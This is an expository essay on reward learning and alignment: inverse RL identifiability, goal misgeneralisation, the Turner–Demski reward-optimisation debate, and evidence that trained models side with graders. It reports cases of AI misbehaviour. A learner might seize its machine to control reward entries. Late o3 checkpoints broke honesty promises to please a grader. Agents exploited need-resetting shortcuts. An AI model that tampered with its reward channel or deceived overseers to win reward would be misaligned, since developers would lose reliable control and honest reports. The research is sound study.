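Suppose a designer controls the heating in a laboratory with two buttons. Green makes the room warm for the next hour and red makes it cold. The designer gets a reward of 1 for each hour in a warm room and 0 in a cold one, with γ = 0.9. A warm room is worth 1 more than a cold one, so green is worth 0.9 more than red, and the designer presses green 71% of the time.

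Now take any function Φ of the state and change the reward to

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)].

The added part is called a shaping term. If V(s) rises by Φ(s) in every state, the first equation gives

Q̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)] + γ E[V(s′) + Φ(s′)] = Q(s, a) + Φ(s).

Every action in a state gains the same amount, so the choice probabilities do not change. The second equation shows that V(s) rises by Φ(s), so the solution is consistent. Kang proves that it is the only solution.

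In the laboratory, let Φ be −1 when the room is warm and 0 when it is cold.

| Room now | Button | Reward if the designer likes warmth | Reward after shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | Green | 1 | 0.9 |
| Warm | Red | 1 | 0 |
| Cold | Green | 0 | 0.9 |
| Cold | Red | 0 | 0 |

The last column describes a designer who is indifferent to the temperature and likes pressing the green button. This designer also presses green 71% of the time in either room. The learner therefore cannot tell the two designers apart, however long it watches.

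*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Samuel Cohen and Szpruch, 2021; not the Michael Cohen of the camera example) shows how large the ambiguity is. For any choice of state values, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed behaviour. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards but only n(k − 1) independent choice probabilities, which leaves n numbers free. The laboratory has four rewards and two probabilities, so two numbers are free. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with the converse result for economic models, that rewards which produce the same behaviour differ only by a shaping term.

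### When the ambiguity is harmless

A learner that takes over the same two buttons does not need to know whether the designer likes warmth or the button. The discounted shaping terms cancel in pairs along any sequence of states, leaving only Φ of the first state, so shaping changes the total reward of every policy by the same amount. Starting from a warm room, always pressing green is worth 10 to the designer who likes warmth, and always pressing red is worth 1. For the designer who likes the button, the totals are 9 and 0, so the difference between the two policies is 9 in both cases.

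*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows how to calculate such differences without choosing between the rewards. The method uses the logarithm of each action's observed probability as a stand-in for its reward. In the laboratory these logarithms are about −0.34 for green and −1.24 for red, so green is ahead by 0.9 per press, which again adds up to 9. The method also produces confidence intervals, but the investigator must know γ.

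The ambiguity matters once the environment changes. Suppose an electrician swaps the wires, so that green now cools the room. A learner that had taken warmth as its goal would switch to red, while one that had taken pressing the green button as its goal would keep pressing it in a cold room. Cao and colleagues cite the Lucas critique, which describes this danger in economics, as a reason to identify the actual rewards. People's decision rules change with their circumstances, so a rule that summarises past behaviour may fail after a change of policy.

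*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) lets reward depend on the state that follows an action, which helps to locate the danger more exactly. Rewarding the designer with 0.9 whenever the next hour is warm differs from rewarding the designer for being warm now only by a shaping term, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding such a term preserves the best policy in every environment, so this reading would still give the right policy after the rewiring. The harmful step is to assign the 0.9 to pressing the green button instead of to the warm room. While green always warms the room, the two events coincide, and the record contains no case where pressing green leaves the room cold.

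Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever an action's transitions differ between the old and new environments, its average reward in the new one could be any value. For each value, some reward function produces it while fitting the old behaviour perfectly. They note that this result depends on allowing reward to vary with the next state.

### What restores identification

One remedy is to know the reward for a single action in every state, which Magnac and Thesmar proved to be enough when the transitions and γ are also known. Suppose the learner knows that pressing red is worth 0 in either room. Kang's proof gives a procedure for finding the rest:

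1. The choice frequencies give the differences between actions. Here, Q for green exceeds Q for red by 0.9.
2. Since the reward for red is 0, the value of a state satisfies V(s) = γ E[V(s′) after red] − log P(red in s). This has one solution, about 12.4 for both rooms.
3. The reward for each action is Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)], which gives 0.9 for green.

The learner concludes that the designer likes the green button. But if it had known that red was worth 1 in a warm room and 0 in a cold one, the same steps would have led it to conclude that the designer likes warmth. Kang calls the assumption a normalisation because it does not limit which preferences the model can represent. That is fair as long as the learner only compares policies in the environment it has watched. After the rewiring, the choice of normalisation determines which button the learner presses, so the assumed reward has to be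 a fact about the designer rather than a zero chosen for convenience. The same caution applies to the broader family of normalisations that Van der Laan and colleagues allow, which fix the average reward in each state under some reference policy.

Another possible assumption is that reward depends only on the state. Kang gives the exact condition for this to identify the reward up to a constant: no function of the state, other than a constant one, may have the same expected next value under every action. The laboratory meets this condition because green and red lead to different rooms, so the reward is identified as warmth. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a popular method from 2017, is designed to estimate the split between reward and shaping term from data. Kang finds that it succeeds only if reward depends on the state alone, transitions are deterministic, the states are suitably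 connected and covered by the data, and training reaches an exact equilibrium. Kang also describes a 2025 estimator, developed with Yoganarasimhan and others, that can be used in both fields, but no estimator can distinguish, from behaviour alone, between rewards that produce the same behaviour.

The learner can do without such assumptions if it sees the same designer in different circumstances.

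| Circumstances | Presses green if they like warmth | Presses green if they like the button |
|---|---|---|
| Original laboratory | 71% | 71% |
| Wires swapped | 29% | 71% |
| Heater broken, room always cold | 50% | 71% |
| Discount factor 0.5 instead of 0.9 | 62% | 71% |

Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are enough under a condition they call value-distinguishing. Let γ̃ and Ẽ be the discount factor and the expectation in the second environment. The condition is that

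w(s) − γ E[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃ Ẽ[w̃(s′)] for every state and action

holds only if at least one of the functions w and w̃ is constant. The left side is a shaping term that the first environment would hide, and the right side is one that the second would hide. If no shaping term other than a constant can hide in both, the two sets of behaviour together identify the reward up to a constant.

Two environments can differ and still fail this test. Suppose that in one laboratory γ is 0.45 and the heater is reliable, while in another γ is 0.9 but green warms the room only half the time. The greater patience and the worse heater cancel out. A designer who likes warmth presses green 61% of the time in both laboratories, and so does a designer who gets a reward of 0.45 from the button itself. Pairs of environments that nearly fail are also a problem in practice, because small errors in the estimated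 frequencies then cause large errors in the inferred reward.

A deadline can take the place of a second environment. If the laboratory closes for good after the next press, a designer who likes warmth has no reason to prefer either button, but one who likes green still does. Cao and colleagues give two conditions for inferring the reward from behaviour when it stays the same over time and the final state's reward is known. First, the designer must be able to reach any state in the same fixed number of steps. Second, if the discounted time spent in each state is written as a vector, different action sequences must produce as many linearly independent vectors as there are states. Two presses starting from a warm room satisfy both conditions.

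Asking the designer to compare pieces of behaviour may help more than further demonstrations. Skalse and colleagues show that noisy comparisons between all possible fragments of behaviour determine the rewards of all transitions except those that cannot happen. In the laboratory, it would be enough to ask whether the designer prefers pressing red in a warm room or in a cold one, because only a designer who likes warmth would have a preference. The reward for pressing green and getting a cold room would still be unknown, because that never happens.

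### When the designer may be irrational

All these results assume that the learner knows how the designer turns goals into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The learner knows the person's policy π completely and looks for pairs (p, R) with p(R) = π.

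Every reward function belongs to some such pair, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always returns π. Several pairs are easy to write down:

- The person wants nothing and acts this way regardless.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they do in each state and plans only for the immediate reward.
- The person has the opposite of their apparent goal and plans perversely, doing with reward −R what a sensible planner would do with R.

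The last pair reproduces the designer's behaviour in every laboratory. Someone who hates warmth and reliably picks the wrong button presses green 71% of the time with the original wiring and 29% of the time after the swap, so observing the designer in more environments doesn't help. Asking the designer doesn't help either, because the policy covers everything the designer would do, including how they would answer. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to the corrupt reward channel of Everitt and colleagues, with behaviour in place of observed reward, and carry over the conclusion that any policy may have at least half the greatest possible regret.

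The paper's main result is that a preference for simple explanations would not eliminate perverse planners, however far-fetched they seem. Given a short program for the true planner and reward, running it yields the policy, and a few more instructions turn that policy into a planner that follows it whatever the reward. This empty explanation is therefore at most slightly longer than the true one. Reversing the sign of both planner and reward also takes only a few instructions. Even a small difference in length between the true pair and the reversed pair could shift the odds considerably, but the theorem does not establish which pair they would favour, since each is the reverse of the other.

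These results hold for programming languages in which such operations are short, which seems a mild requirement. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would endorse is considerably longer than the empty one, because it has to specify human biases in detail. They support this conjecture by pointing to the variety of human judgements about what is rational.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs "normative assumptions" about goals or rationality that it cannot get from observation. These are link assumptions for behaviour. Even a fairly weak one, such as that the designer gets more of what they want than they would by acting at random, can rule out a lot. It rules out the designer who secretly hates warmth, because they would do worse than chance, and the one who wants nothing, because they could do no better than chance. It does not rule out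 a designer who simply likes doing whatever they do. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, and Armstrong and Mindermann take the broad agreement between people's judgements as a sign that they share the same assumptions.

Most practical methods make a much stronger assumption, such as the choice model above. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) expect any such model to be wrong to some degree outside very narrow settings. They note that this need not matter if the learner only copies behaviour, since a reward function can help it imitate a person without matching that person's intentions. A learner that is supposed to pursue what the designer wants needs a reward function that matches the designer's intentions.

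### Means mistaken for ends

One likely error in the model is about what people are judging when they choose. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, so that eating them is a terminal goal, something she wants for itself. Or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, which makes eating them an instrumental goal. An assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

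In reward learning, a learner confuses value with reward when it treats the value of a state, which includes everything good that may follow, as the state's immediate reward. Marklund and colleagues say that a learned reward function conflates the two if it is a weighted average of reward and value, apart from its scale and an added constant. The weight on value is the degree of conflation.

A three-state example shows how much harm this can do. From a common state, the agent can try to move to an instrumental state, but each attempt has a small chance of success. From the instrumental state, it can stay or move to the terminal state, which sends it back to the common state. The table uses a success chance of 1 in 15 and gives each state's value relative to the common state.

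| State | True reward | Value | Learned reward at 15% conflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental | −1 | 16.8 | 1.7 |
| Terminal | 20 | 18.9 | 19.8 |

A full circuit takes 17 steps on average and earns a true reward of 19, or about 1.1 per step. The learned reward assigns 1.3 per step to a circuit but 1.7 to staying in the instrumental state. An agent trained on the learned reward therefore stays there and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result.

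In this version the switch happens at about 13% conflation. If the terminal reward were 1,000 and the chance of success 1 in 1,000, it would happen at about 0.2%. Marklund and colleagues prove that, in their example, any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, leads to the worst result once the terminal reward is large enough and the common state is hard enough to leave.

A shaping term also rewards progress but does not cause this damage. It adds reward when the agent enters a promising state and removes that reward when the agent leaves, so the agent gains nothing extra by going in circles or, without discounting, by standing still. Conflation rewards the agent again for every step it spends in that state.

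The usual way of learning from comparisons can produce conflation by itself. Suppose people judge short pieces of behaviour by the reward in each piece plus the value of the state where it ends, while the learner assumes they count only the reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that if the comparisons are between single steps from the same state, and together they link all the states, a learner with unlimited data infers a reward function equal to the value function plus a constant. In the three-state example, an agent trained on that function stays in the instrumental state whenever the terminal reward exceeds a modest threshold, which is about 1.08 when the chance of success is 1 in 15.

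A learner with the right model of these choices could undo the mistake. A state's reward is, up to a constant, its value minus the expected value of the next state under the best action. This gives −1.1, −2.1 and 18.9 for the three states, and adding 1.1 to each recovers 0, −1 and 20. The calculation is correct only if the learner knows how the environment works and the people judged the future correctly. It would be harder if raters saw only part of what happened. Marklund and colleagues think that separating reward from value perfectly may be too difficult.

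Marklund and colleagues have less evidence from more realistic settings. In a 2018 study by Ibarz and others, an agent played the video game Montezuma's Revenge with a reward function learned from people. It had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. The learned reward was high as the agent climbed, which fits the theory. The other main case is a hypothetical AI therapist that keeps prompting a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute at a time because a cured patient would provide no more reward. Marklund and colleagues ran no new experiments, their theorems about severe misalignment cover only the three-state example, and they expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for most real cases.

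### The record of the action

The discussion so far has assumed that the learner sees perfectly what the designer does. In practice it sees a record, such as a video or a log of button presses, which reaches it through a physical channel, as a reward would. In the Hear This Idea interview, Michael Cohen points out that two hypotheses then explain the same record. On the distal hypothesis, the designer acted to bring about good things in the world. On the proximal hypothesis, the designer acted so that human-like actions would be recorded on the learner's machine. Every recorded action produces such an entry, whatever else it achieves. A learner that adopted the proximal hypothesis would try to take control of the machine and make sure that such entries kept arriving. Cohen expects the learner to have a similar incentive to test the two hypotheses, although the test would look different.

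A channel can also mislead a learner that has the right kind of hypothesis. Everitt and colleagues describe a channel that systematically misinterprets a supervisor's action in a certain state as a wish to stay there, and so greatly overrates that state. For example, a robot might see a supervisor always stop in a doorway to check a phone and conclude that being in a doorway is highly rewarding. Watching actions provides decoupled feedback, because a choice gives information about the states it could lead to. The supervisor's actions elsewhere may therefore correct the error if misreadings are limited to a few states.

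Actions seem harder to forge than rewards, because a forged reward is a single number, while a forged action has to look like something a person would do and fit its consequences. If a fault in the log swapped the names of two buttons, the learner would see the designer press "red" and the room grow warm. It could then discover the fault by pressing the buttons itself. It has no similar way to check the reading from a wet sensor in the shower. This protection is limited, though. In the doorway example, the supervisor really did stop there, and nothing that followed contradicted the robot's interpretation.

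The log also becomes easier to forge as the learner improves. Cohen expects an advanced imitation learner to be nearly indistinguishable from a person, and a system with that ability could fill a log with convincing actions. In any case, the difficulty of forgery affects whether tampering would succeed, not which hypothesis is true.

A better reason for optimism is Cohen's own caveat that the proximal hypothesis may be less plausible from the start for actions than for rewards. For actions, the proximal hypothesis is also usually false. The card experiment favours R = M because the reward depends on the camera, but most people do not heat a room in order to fill a log. Suppose the designers switch the recorder off for a month and leave the learner a thermometer. If they want warmth, the room will still be warm 71% of the time. If they had pressed green only to produce a certain kind of log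 entry, they would no longer have a reason to prefer green, and the room would be warm about half the time. The learner would need a thermometer it could trust, just as the camera learner needed another view of the box. With such a thermometer, the learner would believe the distal hypothesis more strongly as it gathered evidence.

Staged demonstrations are an exception. Someone who acts out a task to train a robot intends the actions to reach the robot's log, and may well stop when the recorder is off. A learner that ran the same test on these demonstrations would find support for the proximal hypothesis, which would be partly right. Designers who want to avoid this result could rely more on records of what people do for their own purposes.

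## Whether trained learners behave as if they held either hypothesis

The learners described so far weigh hypotheses about their rewards and act on the more probable one. Nobody programs a neural network to do this. Training adjusts the network's settings so that actions followed by high reward become more likely, and the network may or may not come to represent its reward. The AI alignment researchers Alex Turner and Abram Demski have argued online about what this training produces.

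### What reward does to a network

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it earns a lot of reward and, when it can have only one, reliably chooses reward over completing the task. He doubts that ordinary training produces such agents. In his view, reward reinforces whatever computation led to the rewarded action, so a network rewarded for making diamonds may come to care about diamonds without ever predicting a reward. If it learns about its training process only later, it already earns its rewards by making diamonds, so further training may barely change what it cares about. In a note added in 2023, Turner limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly, without a learned model of the world.

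Demski agrees that seeking control of reward is not part of the definition of a reinforcement learner, but he worries that designers have no feedback that would count against a network that does seek it. An accurate model of the process that actually delivers the rewards will predict them at least as well as any equally competent rival. He also tentatively doubts that the order of training matters much. He reads the theory of large networks as implying that all the candidate hypotheses are present in some form from the start, and that a piece of data has much the same effect whenever it arrives. He finds this more plausible for language models than for reinforcement learning. Turner replies that networks do not manage hypotheses about reward, so it does not matter how well such hypotheses predict.

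Demski's argument allows the two hypotheses to tie, as they do when the view of the box is clear. Something else about the training must then break the tie, and the proximal hypothesis gains an advantage only when the learner tries something like the card.

How quickly a network learns to prefer a larger reward could depend heavily on how often it already chooses that reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network chooses between improving the world, for a reward of 0.5, and holding up a card, for a reward of 1. If it chooses the card with probability p, the simplest policy-gradient method with a step size of 1 raises the log-odds of choosing the card by an average of 0.5 × p × (1 − p) per update. The factor p appears because the network learns about the card only by using it.

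| Initial chance of using the card | Average updates before the card is as likely as not |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 27 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 2,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 2,000,000 |

Every update pushes towards the card, as Demski would expect. But if the network starts out very unlikely to try it, training may end before it learns to do so, as Turner would expect. A network that already understands what rewards are might think of the card sooner and so start nearer the top of the table. Turner has since withdrawn one of his 2022 arguments, which assumed that a system's goals form before it knows about reward, because language models read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. He still predicts that ordinary training will not turn a language model into a reward optimiser.

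In the Hear This Idea interview, Michael Cohen answers Turner with an argument that doesn't use the word "reward". He argues that a learner facing one unfamiliar game after another has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal, and that it can interfere with that observation. Cohen thinks that "it just wants to win at chess" and "it believes reward comes from winning at chess" describe the same program. He prefers the second because it shows how strong a built-in bias the program needs to ignore every other explanation of its rewards. He also finds it hard to believe that a system could collect reward far better than any person without trying to.

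The hosts object that evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but few people have that as their goal. Cohen replies that evolution is slow and acts only on lives that people have actually lived. It has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks, for example. A learning algorithm with a good model of the world could test a policy in imagined situations and correct it before those situations arose.

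A network that does the task even though it knows how to get reward without doing it, and could do so, would be evidence for Turner. He would also have to show that the order of training affects the outcome. Demski would have to show that training moves networks towards the proximal hypothesis when the two hypotheses recommend different actions; the absence of a penalty would not be enough. Cohen's claim is about systems that work out new goals as they go, so a test on a narrow game-player could not refute it. Clear-view training alone cannot support any of the three claims.

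### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same actions. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. They called this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent could still avoid enemies and obstacles but pursued the wrong goal.

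Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the failure and found that less variety in position could also be enough, as agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere. In a maze, however, Langosco and colleagues placed cheese at random in a region near one corner, and agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

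In another maze, researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Pursuing the colour or the shape would have earned the same reward in training, so the preference for colour came from the network and the training method, which had the same role as a Bayesian learner's prior.

A success rate is weak evidence of which goal an agent has learned. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, an agent trained with the coin at the end still collected it in 59.13% of 50,000 levels where the coin was placed at random. An agent that runs to the right will often run into the coin without seeking it. The paper suggests that the agent may have slightly outperformed a baseline only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues used an invisible coin to estimate how often an agent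 would hit one by accident.

They also found two proxies in a single learner. Their training method uses an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates near the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the actor reached a wall it could walk through, it kept going right all 114 times. The two components therefore behaved as if they held different hypotheses.

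Cohen regards goal misgeneralisation as a failure to stay open to other possible goals. A good learner that found a coin in a new place would try whichever goal seemed more plausible, then adjust its behaviour based on the reward. In most of these tests, the agents could not adjust because the researchers had stopped training them. The tests therefore show how past rewards shaped a network, but not what a learner would infer from new rewards.

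### How rare can the informative cases be?

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied the share of "distinguishing" levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in 10. In these levels, pursuing the proxy goal can reduce the true reward the agent receives.

They prove that ordinary training can fail when distinguishing levels are rare. Suppose total reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, and a fraction α of levels are distinguishing. An agent that always pursues the proxy does as well as possible in the other levels and loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. If α is no greater than ε, training that stops once the agent is within ε of the best possible average may produce an agent that pursues the proxy.

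This is consistent with the earlier result that a card in one reading out of a thousand identifies what the reward depends on, because that result assumes unlimited data and a learner that extracts everything from it. A learner whose training stops within 1% of the best average can ignore anything that happens in fewer than 1% of levels.

| Environment | Intended goal | Proxy | Distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
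|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on the levels where the agent's regret is greatest. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so an ideal method would concentrate on those levels. The researchers prove that if an agent can see which level it is in and its worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest possible, then its true reward is within ε of the best possible under any mixture of levels.

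Practical methods were partly successful. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods succeeded when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The most advanced method, when given the exact best score for each level, succeeded in all three environments at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels. When it had to estimate the best score from experience, it did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests, because agents seldom achieved high scores by chance in the distinguishing levels.

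These results do not carry over directly to the reward channel. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is correct in distinguishing levels, so more of those levels teach the agent to want cheese. With Cohen's camera, the informative cases are those with a card in place, where the reward comes from the card. Training on more of them would teach the network to hold up cards, and a method that looked for high regret under that reward would select them. The designers would first have to correct the rewards, which requires knowing the number on the box.

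### A shortcut that the search never saw

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, selected a reward and then tested it with a shortcut that had not existed during selection. He used an automated search to look for an extra reward that would help agents learn tasks in small grid worlds. Each candidate reward gave the agent four "needs", which it could relieve by seeing a new view, picking up an object, dropping one, or opening or closing something. The agent gained reward when its needs fell and lost reward when they rose, and it also received a reward for completing the task.

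The search seemed to work. On a task not used in the search, agents with the selected reward succeeded 46% of the time, averaged over training, compared with 0.4% for agents with only the task reward. Agents with an older reward did better, at 77%, but that reward relied on Metoyer specifying which keys and doors mattered on the task.

Metoyer then trained new agents on one of the original tasks, which involves finding a key and opening a door. For half of the agents, an otherwise useless action reset all four needs to zero without penalty.

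| | Action does nothing | Action resets the needs |
|---|---|---|
| Average success during training | 83% | 14% |
| Agents that learned to solve the task | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Extra reward per episode | 0.592 | 0.637 |
| Share of steps spent on the action, last tenth of training | 0.004% | 7.9% |

Agents with only the task reward averaged 29% in a separate set of runs, so the extra reward was worse than none when the shortcut was available. Metoyer predicted the collapse in a public document before running the test. The search could not have prevented it, because when there is no shortcut, a reward that resists the shortcut produces the same scores as one that is vulnerable to it.

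The agents do not seem to have become reward optimisers, because an agent that maximised its total reward would have pressed the button and then gone to find the key. The extra reward over an episode equals V at the start minus V at the end, where V is the weighted total of squared needs. For the selected reward, this difference cannot exceed 0.640, however often the agent presses the button. The shortcut added about 0.045 to the agents' reward per episode, but most of them gave up the reward for solving the task.

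Their behaviour was also close to random. A policy that chose evenly among the seven actions would press the button on 14.3% of steps, more often than these agents did at the end of training. Metoyer therefore treats the fall in success, rather than the number of presses, as the main evidence. The result fits Turner's account, in which reward shapes behaviour without becoming its goal. It also shows that training can teach an agent a shortcut instead of the intended task even if nothing in the agent aims at reward. In the calculation above, these agents started near the top of the table, because an untrained network presses the button about one time in seven.

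Turner cites an experiment at Anthropic that gave a language model progressively more serious ways to game its training, ending with the chance to rewrite its own reward function. The model almost never rewrote it. But a model can pursue reward without changing the code that calculates it, by giving whatever answers it expects to score well.

### Whether language models follow the grader

A grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers in training. If it rewards exactly what the developers want, a model that tries to please the grader and a model that tries to do what the developers want will behave alike. This is the clear view again, with the developers' wishes as W and the grader's verdict as M. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two motives by changing what models believed about W and about M.

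The researchers, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader favoured one way of writing code and the developers favoured another, and in the other copy's documents these preferences were swapped. The documents described only what each party wanted, never how AI models behaved, so the copies had no example to imitate. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and compared their choices.

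An earlier design, which changed beliefs about one party at a time, failed because a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style and concluded that the leadership must want that style too. In the notation used for the box, let a be the weight a model gives to the developers' wishes and b the weight it gives to the grader's. If a document changes both beliefs in the same direction, the model's response depends on a + b, which is all a clear view can reveal. If documents move the beliefs in opposite directions, the response depends on b − a. Højmark and colleagues do not put it in these terms, and real models may combine wishes in more complicated ways, but this is why their comparison can succeed where the earlier one failed.

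The researchers checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right party every time on short programming tasks. They avoided stating the parties' preferences in the prompt because models sometimes recognised such a prompt as a test. One model, for example, sided with users on the grounds that graders would reward it for doing so. A learner that reacts to the test in this way also makes the rival hypotheses hard to tell apart.

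The main results concern checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that developed its capabilities without safety training. In one test the model had to choose between keeping an explicit promise of honesty to a supervisor and breaking it to complete the task.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader rewards completion and the leadership wants honesty | Promises broken if the preferences are reversed | Difference in log-odds |
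|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint was far more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models' tendency to side with the grader also rose during training, though by different amounts. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and the leadership, the results changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints were just more responsive to documents of any kind. In a separate open-weight model, training that rewarded cheating on tests raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

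The promise test is also relevant to the difference between what a reward depends on and what its designers intended. The late checkpoint had learned from the documents that the leadership wanted honesty, but it broke its promise anyway. Better information about the developers' intentions would not have corrected this, because the model's behaviour depended more on its prediction of what the grader would reward.

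This is evidence for Demski's side, since the rewards had evidently not prevented grader-seeking, which rose with training. It does not show that the model meets Turner's definition of a reward optimiser. In the promise test, the model earned its reward by completing the task, so it never had to choose between reward without the task and the task without reward. Højmark and colleagues also count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for itself or as a means to something else. Their results apply only to the kinds of task they tested, and they acknowledge that an unnoticed difference between the documents could have favoured one party.

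Models' written reasoning gives further hints. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and aimed their final action at the grader in 39–42%. Turner points out that a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do this" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating how AI systems talk in its training text, seeking reward for some further purpose, or valuing reward for its own sake.

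Some evidence comes from inside the networks. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of being graded in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed an internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its reward fell. This intervention shows that the model was using the representation, which a correlation could not have shown.

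### Inferring beliefs from behaviour

Designers usually have less information than this. They see what a trained system does and want to predict what it will do somewhere new. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how well one can predict from observed behaviour what an agent will do after an intervention that was absent from training. They assume that the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility according to its own causal model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the training environment.

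Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In training, 40% of patients have good blood pressure. Among them, A succeeds half the time and B always succeeds. Among the rest, each succeeds a third of the time. Now suppose every patient also takes a drug that gives them good blood pressure. Nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond to either treatment once the drug had changed their blood pressure, so the agent's model could predict any outcome for them, even though B looks like the obvious choice.

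| | Success already seen, as a share of all patients | Lowest possible success with the drug | Highest possible success with the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| Treatment B | 40% | 40% | 100% |

The ranges overlap, so an observer can't rule out either choice. Bellot and colleagues give two models that match the training data perfectly but differ on which drug works better. In one, A would succeed for 20% of patients and B for 80%. In the other, A would succeed for 80% and B for 40%.

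They prove that an observer can exclude an action exactly when its best case is worse than some other action's worst case. With the success rates above, B's worst case exceeds A's best case once more than two thirds of the training patients have good blood pressure. The more often training resembled the new situation, the more an observer can conclude from the record. Observing the agent in several environments also narrows the range between each action's best and worst cases. But if the agent knows only that something about a variable has changed, not how it changed, the observer cannot exclude any action.

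Bellot and colleagues do not discuss the box and the camera, but their result can be applied to that case. If nobody held up a card in training, then the share of training that resembled the new situation is zero, and the ranges for "use the card" and "improve the world" both run from 0 to 1. The designers would then have no bound on how the learner would behave with a card in reach, however often it had improved the world in training.

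The ranges grow wider if the agent has adopted a goal of its own. Suppose the medical AI pursues a private notion of health, which agrees with the official measure at least 90% of the time when that measure shows success. The observer can then be sure only that B is no more than 0.64 worse than A in the agent's estimation, compared with 0.4 in the original example. Without any assumption about how the two goals are related, the behaviour provides no information about the agent's choice.

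### Beliefs and goals together

If designers do know the goal, they can learn much more by experimenting on the agent. Levine's survey *Math for AI Safety* (2026) explains a theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that respond well to a wide range of interventions. For almost all environments of a certain kind, an observer who knows such an agent's utility function can reconstruct its causal model by noting where its choices switch.

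The same method works in a simple form on the box and the camera. Suppose the designers know that a learner maximises its reward. The box reads 0.40, a card reading 1.00 is within reach, and the designers offer the learner a choice between using the card and doing a job that would raise the box to x. If the learner gives the proximal hypothesis a probability of p, it expects a reward of 0.4 + 0.6p from the card and x from the job. The designers can vary x until the learner is indifferent between the two. If this happens when x is 0.70, p is one half.

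The inference depends on knowing the learner's goal. A second learner might know exactly how the equipment works and care equally about the number on the box and the number in front of the camera. The job is worth x to it and the card is worth 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 1.00 = 0.70, so it switches at x = 0.70. The first learner switches at the same point because it is unsure about its reward, not because it has mixed goals. Levine notes that this ambiguity is general, since the same behaviour fits many pairings of a goal with a model of the world. Armstrong and Mindermann's result about people is similar, but it pairs the goal with a planner instead of beliefs.

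Changing the learner's beliefs could separate the two. If the designers convinced both learners that reward depends only on the number on the box, the first would stop using the card whenever the job offered more than 0.40. The second would continue as before, because it never cared about reward. Højmark and colleagues did something similar with their documents. The main difficulty with both methods is making sure that the learner has absorbed the new belief and no other.

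### What a cheating rate leaves open

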